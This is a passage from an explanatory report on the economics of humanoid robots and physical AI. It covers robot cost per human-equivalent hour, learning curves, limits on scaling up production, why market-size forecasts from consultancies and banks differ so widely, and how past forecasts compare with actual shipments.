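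McKinsey, a consultancy, sets a target price instead of a payback period. Humanoid prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 each, and McKinsey thinks the price must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in mainstream industries. That target is reasonable according to the formula. At quarter speed and with one supervisor per ten robots, a robot matches the cost of a $25-an-hour worker at a price of $65,000 if it needs no upkeep, or about $43,000 if yearly upkeep costs 10% of the purchase price.

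A brief by the consultancy Bain predicts that within five years robots will do a wide range of physical tasks at a cost that rivals or beats human labour. It also predicts that humanoids will be active 24 hours a day, but gives no robot price or wage to support the cost claim. Bain's *Humanoid Robots* (2026), published in January, is more cautious and places the core technologies years away from human-level capability. Robotics and Automation News quotes Bain's 2025 technology report as calling today's humanoids "heavily dependent on human input", which suggests that supervision costs are high.

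Roland Berger expects advanced humanoids priced at $20,000 to $30,000 to cost about $2 an hour. *The Sub 10 Dollar Hourly Wage*, from the investment bank William Blair, forecasts that operating costs will fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. The table puts each source's robot price into the worked example, assuming that robots work at a quarter of human speed, with one supervisor per ten robots and no upkeep.

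| Source | Robot price | Claim | Human-equivalent hour in the worked example | What the source sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDTechEx, in EMSNow | $37,000 in 2030 | Under $5 an operating hour by about 2030, in heavy use | $19 | Market reports |
| McKinsey | $20,000–50,000 | Price needed to compete with people | $16–22 | Consulting |
| Bain | Not stated | Rivals or beats human labour within five years | n/a | Consulting |
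| Roland Berger | $20,000–30,000 in 2035 | About $2 an hour | $16–18 | Consulting |
| William Blair | $20,000–30,000 at scale | Under $10 an hour by the early 2030s | $16–18 | Investment banking |

The gap between $2 and $16 an hour comes almost entirely from speed and supervision. The purchase price of a $25,000 robot works out to $1.25 an hour over 20,000 hours, so a total of $2 is possible only if the robot needs almost no supervision. That $2 is comparable with a wage only if the robot works as fast as a person. All five firms earn money from companies interested in humanoids, which gives them a reason to stress the potential. McKinsey and Bain also describe the obstacles at length, perhaps because their clients would lose money by buying too early.

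### Robot prices and learning curves

Forecasters expect prices to fall because manufacturers usually get cheaper as they make more. A *learning curve* expresses this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost, $b$, with each doubling of production. After $n$ doublings, a product that first cost $c_0$ costs

$$c_n = c_0\,(1-b)^n.$$

Todd starts with a $100,000 humanoid and production of about 10,000 a year, and assumes that cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, a rate taken from solar power. Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold, to 10 million a year, and cut the cost to $100,000 × $0.8^{10}$, or about $10,700. Todd then argues that a humanoid needs only a tenth of a car's materials, and that its cost might eventually reach $1,000 to $2,000.

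Todd cites estimates that costs in other industries fall by 5% to 40% with each doubling of production. After ten doublings, the $100,000 robot would still cost about $60,000 at a 5% rate, but only about $600 at 40%. Nobody yet has a reliable rate for humanoids.

IDTechEx's forecast of a fall from $114,700 to $37,000 is fairly modest by this measure. The 68% drop would take about five doublings of production, at a 20% reduction per doubling. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. Five doublings at that pace would take two and a half years, while IDTechEx's forecast covers six.

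The Chinese company Unitree provides a real example, because it had to publish its accounts to list on the stock exchange. Its humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023 and 166,400 yuan (about $24,000) in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that it sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives a three-year total of 5,632, which leaves about 5,200 for 2025. Sales therefore doubled ten times from 2023 to 2025, as in Todd's calculation, but the price fell by 72%, or about 12% per doubling.

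Most of that fall in price came from Unitree making less profit on each robot. Its gross margin on humanoids dropped from 87.67% to 63.18%, which means the average robot cost about 73,000 yuan to make in 2023 and 61,000 yuan in 2025. That is a fall of only 16%, or less than 2% per doubling, even though Unitree had moved to smaller models. The 2023 figure covers only five robots, so this is weak evidence about the long-run rate, but it shows that prices can fall much faster than costs.

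Unitree's cheapest humanoids already cost less than McKinsey's target. Its G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and its R1 Air at 29,900 yuan ($4,300), while Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* puts comparable foreign machines at $30,000 to more than $130,000. The low price does not make them a good buy for a factory. McKinsey describes the Unitree humanoids priced below $10,000 as having limited safety features and almost no carrying capacity. Unitree sells its humanoids mainly to universities and research institutes.

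Even a very cheap robot saves less than its price suggests. At $2,000, the robot in the worked example would cost ten cents an hour to own, but the equivalent of an hour of human work would still cost $12.40, nearly all of it for supervision. Todd's estimate that a humanoid will eventually cost under $1 an hour to run, and possibly under 20 cents, depends on robots being able to truly substitute for people.

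### How fast production could grow

Prices can fall along a learning curve only as fast as factories increase output. Denain and Rivière, who also wrote the study of robot readiness described earlier, estimated how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Assuming that demand jumped at the end of 2027, they estimated yearly output by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière first looked at how fast production grew in past emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. World production of small attack drones grew 1.11-fold a year before the war in Ukraine and 1.32-fold a year after it began. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Denain and Rivière then checked whether factories and parts suppliers could keep up.

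| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a good central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | About 3–8 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million |
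| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The figure for arms uses Denain and Rivière's estimate that established types could double every 10 to 16 months after such a jump. The figure for wheeled robots is based only on past emergencies, without a check on parts. Denain and Rivière do not expect humanoid output to keep doubling every six months, because it has grown from a tiny base with few industrial buyers.

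The first delay is building new factories. A Chinese company with unlimited money could open one in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more. A car maker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

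The scarcest parts are *reducers*, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids, 30 times the number made in 2025. Suppliers plan to make four times as many reducers by 2030, and after a jump in demand they might make 10 to 30 times as many. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, which would reduce the number of humanoids that could be built. Cameras, batteries and bearings are not a constraint, because other industries already buy them in huge numbers.

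Todd's estimate, based on weight, is far larger. The world's car factories make about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, so if they converted to making 80-kilogram robots at half their efficiency, they could reach almost a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. But a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the current output. Todd acknowledges that some part might become the bottleneck, and calculates that without the car factories, production would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Neither estimate includes the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which could greatly speed up growth in the later years.

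Shortages could also keep prices high. Raising production from 16,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 3 million would take about seven doublings, enough to cut costs by almost 80% at Todd's rate. But if buyers wanted far more robots than factories could make, manufacturers would have little reason to pass on the savings.

### What better simulation can and cannot cut

Simulation can lower the cost of robot work mainly by making policies more reliable. The robot in the worked example does 1,000 human-equivalent hours of work a year, so raising its success rate from 96% to 99% would save its owner $9,000 a year. The invented country's warehouses spend only $300 a year per robot on simulation. A developer could therefore justify spending much more than that on simulation if it delivered the three-point gain. But the last few points may have to come from real data, as in the co-training experiments.

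Simulation can also shorten set-up at each new site or job. Suppose a robot changes jobs every year, and an engineer at $80 an hour needs two weeks to prepare it each time. Over five years that costs $32,000, which adds $6.40 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour. If a simulated copy of the site cut the work to two days, the added cost would fall to $1.28. The saving per hour is smaller when many identical robots share one set-up, as in a large warehouse.

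Some assembly jobs can be set up quickly without simulation. Voigt and Haddadin's system took between 15 minutes and two days to set up for a new one, with no human demonstrations either. They programmed the basic phases of an insertion (approach, contact and push) rather than training a large neural network, and let the robot find 33 settings, such as how stiff to be and how hard to push, by trial and error on the real machine. It learned to insert each of 22 plugs, keys and sockets in under an hour and did so reliably, provided it knew where the hole was. The best conventional reinforcement learning, also on real robots, succeeded 46% of the time on average.

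They contrast this with IndustReal, an earlier system that used thousands of GPU-hours of simulation. It reached 83% on simple 3D-printed pegs and failed on electronic connectors. Because simulators model contact badly, simulation is probably a poor investment for tight fits, though it would avoid damaging real parts. In Voigt and Haddadin's tests, one learning method damaged 31 objects on the real robots.

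Simulated practice does little to lower the cost of motors, gears or repairs. William Blair estimates that actuators and joints, the parts that move the limbs, account for more than half the cost of building a humanoid. Roland Berger expects the parts for an advanced model to cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 for actuators. Engineering software like Ansys's can help design longer-lasting gearboxes, but technicians will still have to replace worn hands. McKinsey recommends joints and limbs that they can swap quickly.

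Cheaper hardware would make reliability matter more. In the worked example, a $60,000 robot costs $24 an hour, and supervision accounts for $12 of that. If the robot cost $10,000, supervision would account for $12 of $14, and a buyer would gain far more from a robot that needed less supervision than from another price cut.

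## How analysts estimate the size of the market

Published estimates of the physical AI market run from $1.5 billion for 2026 to $25 trillion a year by 2050. Most of the gap comes from what forecasters count, though they also disagree about how fast robots will spread. Some add up the sales of firms that make robot parts, while others add up the pay of everyone whose job a robot might one day do. The press calls both totals the *total addressable market*, which properly means the yearly revenue sellers would earn if every customer who could use a product bought it.

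### Counting the pay of replaceable work

To size the market from wages, an analyst lists every occupation with its number of workers and average pay, estimates the share of each occupation's work that robots could take over, and multiplies. If $E_j$ is the number of workers in occupation $j$, $w_j$ their yearly pay and $s_j$ the share, the total is

$$V = \sum_j E_j\,w_j\,s_j .$$

The invented country has 100,000 warehouse pickers who each earn $40,000 a year, and a 30% share of their total pay is $1.2 billion a year. The numbers of workers and their pay come from official statistics, but the share is a judgement, and doubling it doubles the estimated market.

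*Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the investment bank William Blair, applied this method to the United States. It ranked occupations on repetition, physicality, environment, dexterity and "human dependency", and found $1.3–1.7 trillion of yearly wages in jobs with meaningful physical exposure. Its medium-term figure of $3.8–5.4 trillion is the total pay in five whole sectors, including manufacturing (12.8 million people) and health care (18–20 million). This in effect sets the share at 100% for these sectors, so the figure includes the pay of surgeons, hospital accountants and factory managers, although the same ranking puts professional and management jobs among the least exposed.

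### Counting machines

Analysts can also estimate how many robots will be in use and work out yearly sales from that. Buyers replace robots that wear out and add new ones while the fleet grows, so

$$\text{yearly revenue} \approx P\left(\frac{N}{L} + \Delta N\right),$$

where $P$ is the price, $N$ the number of robots in use, $L$ their working life in years and $\Delta N$ the year's growth in the fleet. A steady fleet of 100,000 robots that cost $50,000 and last five years brings in $1 billion a year, as in the earlier example.

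Sales can be much less steady while the fleet is being built up. If the invented country's warehouses bought their whole fleet in two years, robot makers would sell 50,000 machines a year, then almost none for three years until the first ones wore out. Factories built for the peak would stand idle. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley's analysts warned investors that humanoid makers could face excess capacity in the long run, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

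Analysts can base estimates of the industrial robot market on the number of robots already in use. According to Sparenblek and colleagues, China had about 2.03 million in use in 2024 and installed 295,000 that year, or about one new robot for every seven in use. To estimate the market for humanoids, analysts have to assume the fleet size, working life and price.

### Borrowing the growth of an earlier product

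An *adoption curve* is one way to estimate a future fleet. New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then level off, and a common formula for this is

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the speed and $t_0$ the year in which the fleet reaches half the ceiling. Analysts usually take the speed or the ceiling from an earlier product. Roland Berger, for example, based its humanoid forecast partly on how quickly supply chains had expanded in other industries.

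When analysts estimate the market for humanoids from sales of an earlier product, the choice of product can decide the result. Sparenblek and colleagues check their wage-based estimate against cars. If humanoid makers sold as many machines as the 96.4 million vehicles built in 2025, at $20,000 each, they would take in $1.9 trillion a year. But factories are the most likely early buyers of humanoids, so industrial robots are a reasonable comparison too. Deloitte, the consultancy, reports that sales of industrial robots have been flat at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021. Selling that many humanoids at $20,000 each would bring in $10 billion a year, about 1/190 as much.

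### Extending sellers' revenue

Market-research firms mostly start with what sellers earn now and apply a growth rate. For MarketsandMarkets' *Physical AI Market*, researchers read company accounts, interviewed people in the industry and put the market at $0.89 billion in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. They then projected growth of 47.2% a year:

$$1.50 \times 1.472^{6} \approx \$15 \text{ billion in 2032}.$$

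At 30% a year, the result would be $7 billion. Analysts have very few years of sales from which to estimate growth in such a young market, and small errors in the rate compound.

Firms also start from different market sizes. UBS's *Beyond AI* forecasts that the market for humanoids and automation will reach $402 billion within a decade, growing 11% a year. If the forecast covers ten years, UBS started from about $142 billion, almost a hundred times MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2026.

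The most recent forecast of this kind measures the market in machines instead of money. Yano Research Institute's *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026), published in November, covers seven types of robot, including industrial arms, humanoids and drones, and counts only those that use physical AI. Yano expects makers to ship about 100,000 in 2026, 47.7% more than in 2025, and 3.21 million in 2035. Shipments would have to grow about 47% a year from 2026 to 2035, so Yano appears to have carried the 2026 growth rate forward.

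### Morgan Stanley's long-range model

Morgan Stanley's estimates are the most widely quoted, and its analysts have explained enough of their model for outsiders to check it. *Almost Human* (2024) describes how the team examined 831 US job classifications and surveyed 40 sectors to judge how much of the work humanoids could do over time. The team forecast 40,000 humanoids in the United States by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* (2024) estimates the affected pay at $357 billion in 2040 and roughly $3 trillion in 2050, when robots could affect 75% of occupations and 40% of employees.

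Dividing the pay by the number of robots gives about $44,600 per robot in 2040 and $47,600 in 2050, close to the median American wage. The 63 million robots are also 40% of 157 million, roughly the number of people employed in the United States today. The analysts therefore seem to have counted one robot as one worker. The $60,000 robot in the earlier cost example does 1,000 human-equivalent hours a year, about half a full-time job, so employers would need 126 million of them to do $3 trillion of work. At full human speed, the same robot would do two full-time jobs, and 31.5 million would be enough.

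The three US forecasts fit an adoption curve with a ceiling of 65 million robots, a speed of 0.54 and a halfway point around 2044. Morgan Stanley has not said that it used this formula, but the fit shows how little analysts can learn about the ceiling from early sales. A curve with the same speed, a ceiling of 6.5 million and a halfway point around 2039 also gives 40,000 robots in 2030. In 2035 the larger market would have about 600,000 robots and the smaller one about 560,000, so even an exact count that year would barely help analysts tell which market the country was heading for.

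Jonas gave two global figures in Morgan Stanley's *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025). The first is $40 trillion, or $10,000 for each of the world's 4 billion workers. The second is $5 trillion by 2050, which Jonas described as the replacement value of units sold into a population of about 1 billion humanoids. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*, an Investing.com article, gives the second figure more exactly as $4.7 trillion of annual revenue. CnTechPost reports that by May 2026 the bank had raised it to $7.5 trillion for the same number of robots.

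The $4.7 trillion must be yearly sales, because spread over the whole fleet of 1 billion robots it would come to less than $5,000 each. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) expects a humanoid in 2050 to cost $50,000 in high-income countries and as little as $15,000 elsewhere. At the high price, $4.7 trillion would buy 94 million robots a year, and at the low price 313 million. If a quarter sold at the high price and the rest at the low one, the average price would be $23,750 and sales would be about 198 million a year. That is roughly the number needed each year to maintain a fleet of 1 billion robots that last five years.

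These figures are consistent only if the fleet has nearly stopped growing by 2050. The Investing.com article gives 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, and reaching a billion by 2050 would take growth of about 34% a year. If the fleet were still growing that fast in 2050, buyers would need 250 million new robots that year before replacing any old ones, and the average price would have to be under $19,000.

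Factories could probably build 198 million robots a year by 2050. Output would have to double 13 or 14 times from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, or once every 22 months, and it has recently doubled every six months. At 80 kilograms each, the robots would weigh about an eighth as much as the cars the world makes in a year. Supplying the gears would be harder, since at six planetary reducers per robot, suppliers would have to make 400 times as many as they do now.

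Demand is harder to justify. A worker who earns $10,000 for 2,000 hours costs $5 an hour. A $15,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed, with one equally paid supervisor for every ten robots, also costs $5 per human-equivalent hour before repairs. An employer in a country with average pay would therefore save nothing until robots became faster or needed less help. Jonas warned that long-range scenarios like these carry a lot of "false precision".

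### How much of the spread comes from definitions

MarketsandMarkets and *The Global Physical AI Market 2026–2040* (2026), a report sold by MarketPublishers, both estimate the size of "the physical AI market" in 2026, but the second estimate is 255 times the first. MarketsandMarkets counts processors, sensors, motors, software and services for robots with AI on board. The MarketPublishers report also counts self-driving vehicles, air taxis, smart lifts and windows, and wearable electronics, its largest near-term segment. Most definitions of physical AI would leave out smartwatches, because they sense the world but don't move anything in it. MarketsandMarkets' definition also leaves out products that others count. Nvidia alone earns about $10 billion a year from what it calls physical AI, more than six times MarketsandMarkets' total for the whole industry, because Nvidia includes cars and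 probably the servers that train robots.

*Physical AI*, a guide for executives by PwC's strategy consultancy, Strategy&, forecasts a market between these extremes, worth about €430 billion (roughly $500 billion) by 2030. About €171 billion of that is in the car industry and €69 billion in factories and warehouses. The forecast includes chips, data centres, simulation software and installation work as well as machines.

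Barclays expects a humanoid market of $30–200 billion in 2035, according to Wright's *AI gets physical* (2026). It expects $0.5–1.4 trillion for physical AI, which also includes self-driving vehicles, industrial automation and drones. For the same year, Roland Berger expects $300 billion for humanoids alone in its baseline case and $750 billion in its optimistic case. Morgan Stanley forecasts $2.6 trillion for all robots in 2035, according to the German fund manager DJE. For 2050, Morgan Stanley expects $25 trillion, counting only hardware, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Yearbook (Part One)* (2025).

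| Forecast | What it counts | Year | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | Parts, software and services for AI robots | 2026 | $1.5 billion | Sellers' revenue and a growth rate |
| MarketPublishers | Robots, vehicles, wearables, smart buildings, air taxis | 2026 | $383 billion | Forecasts by sector |
| Strategy&, in *Physical AI* | Machines, chips, data centres, software, installation | 2030 | €430 billion | Own analysis by sector |
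| Barclays, in Wright | Humanoids | 2035 | $30–200 billion | Adoption scenarios |
| Roland Berger | Humanoids | 2035 | $300–750 billion | Unit costs, demand and growth in other industries |
| UBS | Humanoids and automation | Within a decade | $402 billion | Growth rate |
| Barclays, in Wright | All physical AI | 2035 | $0.5–1.4 trillion | Adoption scenarios |
| Morgan Stanley, in DJE | All robots | 2035 | $2.6 trillion | Machines sold and their prices |
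| Morgan Stanley, in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* | Humanoids | 2050 | $4.7 trillion | Machines sold and their prices |
| Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn | All robots, hardware only | 2050 | $25 trillion | Machines sold and their prices |
| Morgan Stanley | Pay of all the world's workers | Today | $40 trillion | Workers times average pay |

The 2035 rows show roughly how much of the gap between estimates comes from definitions and how much from real disagreement. The geometric midpoints of Barclays' ranges are about $77 billion for humanoids and about $840 billion for all physical AI, so widening the definition multiplies its estimate by 11. Morgan Stanley's $2.6 trillion is only 3 times the larger figure, and part of that difference is also due to definitions, since Morgan Stanley includes household robots. On a logarithmic scale, definitions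 explain at least two-thirds of the gap between $77 billion and $2.6 trillion.

Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely even when they cover the same machine. The midpoint of Roland Berger's range is about six times the midpoint of Barclays'. Bain's *Humanoid robots at work* cites projections for 2035 from $38 billion to more than $200 billion, so even Roland Berger's baseline is higher than most.

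Forecasters also define robots differently. The International Federation of Robotics, whose statistics most analysts use, does not count drones or self-driving cars, but Morgan Stanley counts both. Its 2025 total of about $100 billion covers 24 million machines at an average of $4,200, and its 2050 total of $25 trillion covers 1.4 billion at an average of $17,900. The average rises because the bank expects expensive machines to make up a larger share of the machines sold. More than half of the $25 trillion comes from humanoids and robotaxis, as Maliarenko reports in the investment outlet Oninvest. Differing definitions also affect bank forecasts of the number of robots in use. Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* predicts 1.3 billion robots by 2035, a hundred times Morgan Stanley's 13 million humanoids, because Citi counts every kind of AI robot that moves, including cleaning robots.

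Some totals count the same money twice. The price of a $50,000 robot already includes its $3,000 computer, so adding computer sales to robot sales counts $53,000 when the buyer spent $50,000. Roland Berger comes close to doing this when it lists component and equipment markets beside $4 trillion of robot sales in 2050. The summary of Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* page includes supply chains and repairs in the $5 trillion, but the main text adds them on top.

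Morgan Stanley forecasts that China's humanoid market will grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion and 446,000 robots in 2030, counting only sales to outside customers, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The total would therefore leave out humanoids that a car maker built for its own plants.

The figures within a single forecast can also be inconsistent. Roland Berger's optimistic case has 30 million humanoids sold in 2035, and its parts costs imply that half are entry-level models. At its prices of $20,000–30,000 for an advanced robot and $8,000–10,000 for an entry-level one, sales would total $420–600 billion. The published market size of $750 billion requires an average price of $25,000, so either it includes something besides the robots or the prices and the total rest on different assumptions.

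Journalists also introduce errors. Quinn's *“Physical AI” Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035* gives Barclays' low case as $40 billion, while Wright gives $30 billion. Quinn's headline also applies the $200 billion figure to all physical AI, but in Barclays' *Humanoid Robotics On Track to Become a $200 Billion Market by 2035* it covers only humanoids.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Commerce Department in 2025 that such market numbers are "speculative and lack definitional clarity". It said a few data providers and financial analysts have too much influence on the debate because companies publish little about the robots they buy. The forecasters also have commercial interests. William Blair discloses that it does business with companies it writes about, and Morgan Stanley published its forecast with a list of 100 companies for investors to consider.

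### Why wages are not revenue

Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported Morgan Stanley's $3 trillion of American pay as a total addressable market. Robot makers would collect far less. If 63 million robots cost $50,000 each and last five years, buyers would replace 12.6 million a year and spend $630 billion, about a fifth of that pay. The article also quotes the bank's figure of $60 trillion for embodied AI, another name for physical AI. That is more than half of the world's yearly output, and to collect it robot makers would have to take more than everyone now earns in wages.

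The difference between the pay for a job and the cost of a robot that does it goes first to the robot's buyer. Suppose a robot costs its maker $10,000 a year to supply and does work worth $47,600 a year. The maker could try to charge $40,000 a year, but a rival could offer the same robot for $30,000 and still make a large profit. Prices fall until they are close to costs. Then the warehouses that bought robots compete with each other, and shoppers get part of the saving as lower prices.

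Morgan Stanley's own estimates support the same conclusion. Its analysts expect a humanoid to save $500,000 to $1 million per human worker over 20 years, or $25,000 to $50,000 a year. Subtracting those savings from the $47,600 of pay per robot leaves the robot industry less than half of the pay if savings are at the low end, and nothing if they are at the high end.

Competition doesn't always pass savings on to customers so fully. Nvidia can keep its gross margin at about 75% because customers have few good alternatives, and a robot maker with much better software than its rivals could also keep a large part of the saving. The evidence so far suggests this isn't happening with humanoids, since Unitree cut its average price by 72% in two years as the number of rivals grew. CnTechPost puts Unitree's gross margin at about 60%, which is still high enough for prices to fall further.

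Wages would also change as robots spread, while the $3 trillion keeps them fixed. A textbook model gives a sense of the size. If labour earns 65% of national income and 63 million robots join 157 million workers, labour grows by 40%, and with everything else unchanged wages fall to

$$1.4^{-0.35} \approx 0.89$$

of their old level. The $3 trillion would become $2.7 trillion. Investment in new buildings and equipment would push wages back up over time, but pay in the jobs that robots do best would fall more than the average. A warehouse that can hire pickers for less has less reason to buy a robot, which in turn slows adoption.

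AI that automates office work could raise or lower pay for physical work. Former office workers looking for warehouse jobs would lower it. If cheap AI made the rest of the economy grow quickly, employers might instead raise pay to compete for people who can repair a pipe or lift a patient.

### Shares without evidence behind them

The adoption share matters more than any other number in a wage-based estimate of the market, and forecasters have almost no data to measure it with. Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan both expect about a billion humanoids by 2050, but they disagree about how many will be in homes. JP Morgan expects around half, according to DJE, which is about six times Morgan Stanley's figure of 80 million.

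Forecasts for 2035 differ as well. Roland Berger's baseline has annual humanoid sales rising from 1 million in 2030 to 10 million in 2035. Steady growth between those years would put about 25 million robots into use, roughly twice Morgan Stanley's 13 million. Barclays' *Robots roll out economies rewire* projects that humanoids could make up 4% of China's workforce by 2035. China employs more than 700 million people, so this would be nearly 30 million robots in China alone.

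Morgan Stanley forecasts that 3% of Chinese households will own a humanoid robot by 2050, for a total of about 4 million robots. The published share cannot be right, because these figures imply 133 million households and China's 2020 census counted 494 million. The 3% may refer only to better-off families.

Humanoids also compete with simpler machines for the same work. Oxford Economics questions the business case for the human shape, because a useful robot need not look like a person. If a wheeled arm takes over half of a warehouse's picking, the humanoid market loses that half, but an estimate that counts the wages for all the work a humanoid could do still includes it.

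The sim-to-real gap rarely appears as a number in these forecasts. Barclays calls the move from simulator to real machine a key bottleneck, and Roland Berger says the gap makes purely virtual training unworkable. Neither says how the size of the gap would affect its market estimate, though the effect could be large. Suppose half of the invented country's pickers cost $30 an hour and half cost $20, for an average of $25. A developer's simulator shows a 99% success rate, at which a human-equivalent hour of robot work costs $15 in the earlier example, so robots should be cheaper than pickers at every warehouse. On the real machines, the success rate is 96% and the cost is $24. Only the warehouses that pay $30 buy robots, so a gap of three percentage points halves the market.

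### Why the forecasts could be too low

An estimate based on wages leaves out work that nobody is paid to do, such as most housework and tasks that would be worth doing only if they cost much less, like inspecting every bridge each week. If JP Morgan is right about homes, 500 million household robots at $15,000 each, replaced every five years, would bring in $1.5 trillion a year without replacing any paid work. Jonas suggested that an economy able to manufacture its own labour could grow five or ten times as large, in which case today's $40 trillion of pay would not be a good upper limit for the market.

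Fixed shares also don't account for how fast AI is improving. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such systems could write better robot policies and simulators long before the 2040s, when Morgan Stanley expects most American humanoids to arrive. Robot policies are already improving quickly on Playground's benchmarks. If demand jumped as a result, factories could plausibly build 5–10 million humanoids in 2030, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Three years of that output would exceed the 13 million humanoids Morgan Stanley expects to be in use in 2035.

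Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. Yearly sales of industrial robots support this argument, having stayed flat through five years of rapid progress in AI. Safety approval adds further delay. Sparenblek and colleagues report that certifying one humanoid model in Western markets typically takes 18 to 36 months, and that no company yet has broad approval for unrestricted use in warehouses or factories. Existing robots can receive a better control policy overnight, but a factory still has to change its layout, train staff and decide who is liable when a robot drops something.

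Whichever side is right, the forecasts would change mostly in timing. The adoption curve that fits Morgan Stanley's American figures gives 8 million humanoids in the country in 2040. Moving the whole curve three years earlier raises that to 27 million, and moving it three years later lowers it to 1.7 million. The same shifts change the 2050 figure much less, from 63 million to 65 million or 56 million, because by then the curve is close to the ceiling the forecasters assumed.

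## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Analysts have recently underestimated how many humanoid robots would be shipped and overestimated how many would go to factories and warehouses. Companies promised large driverless fleets by about 2020 but missed that date by many years, and several gave up shortly before robotaxi rides began to multiply.

Goldman Sachs made one of the first forecasts for humanoid robots in late 2022. It expected yearly sales of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years, and up to $154 billion by 2035 if makers solved every problem of design, cost and public acceptance. *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (Goldman Sachs, 2024) raised the main estimate more than sixfold and forecast shipments of 1.4 million robots in 2035. The cost of making a humanoid had fallen 40% in a year, compared with the 15–20% the analysts had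 expected, but they said that progress in AI surprised them most.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 14,000 to 28,000 and then, on 23 June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. Bank of America expected 90,000 worldwide, according to Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car plants would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. The table lists these forecasts after the best-known promises about driverless cars.

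| Forecast | Made | Target year | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, for ride services | August 2016 | 2021 | Never launched; Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Lyft: most of its rides in driverless cars | September 2016 | 2021 | Almost none; Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors: robotaxi service in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | First paid driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
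| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for 1 million trips a day | March 2018 | About 2022 | About 57,000 rides a day in February 2026 |
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | No service until June 2025, then a small one in Austin, Texas |
| Goldman Sachs: humanoid sales of at least $6 billion a year ($154 billion at best) | Late 2022 | 2032–2037 (2035 at best) | About $0.4 billion in 2025; perhaps $1.6 billion in 2026 |
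| Goldman Sachs: humanoid sales of $38 billion a year | Early 2024 | 2035 | As above |
| Morgan Stanley: 14,000 humanoids in China | By January 2026 | 2026 | Passed by June |
| Morgan Stanley: 28,000 humanoids in China | Early 2026 | 2026 | Passed by September |
| Bank of America: 90,000 humanoids worldwide | By March 2026 | 2026 | Over 38,000 by September |
| Morgan Stanley: 50,000 humanoids in China | June 2026 | 2026 | Within reach |
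| Counterpoint Research: 72% of new humanoids in logistics, manufacturing and car plants | January 2026 | 2027 | 18% in the first half of 2026 |

### How many humanoids have shipped

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid shipments. For 2025, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a higher total than the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, the estimates from lowest to highest come from Smart Analytics Global, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*; Counterpoint Research (2026); IDC, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026); and a Chinese industry alliance, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

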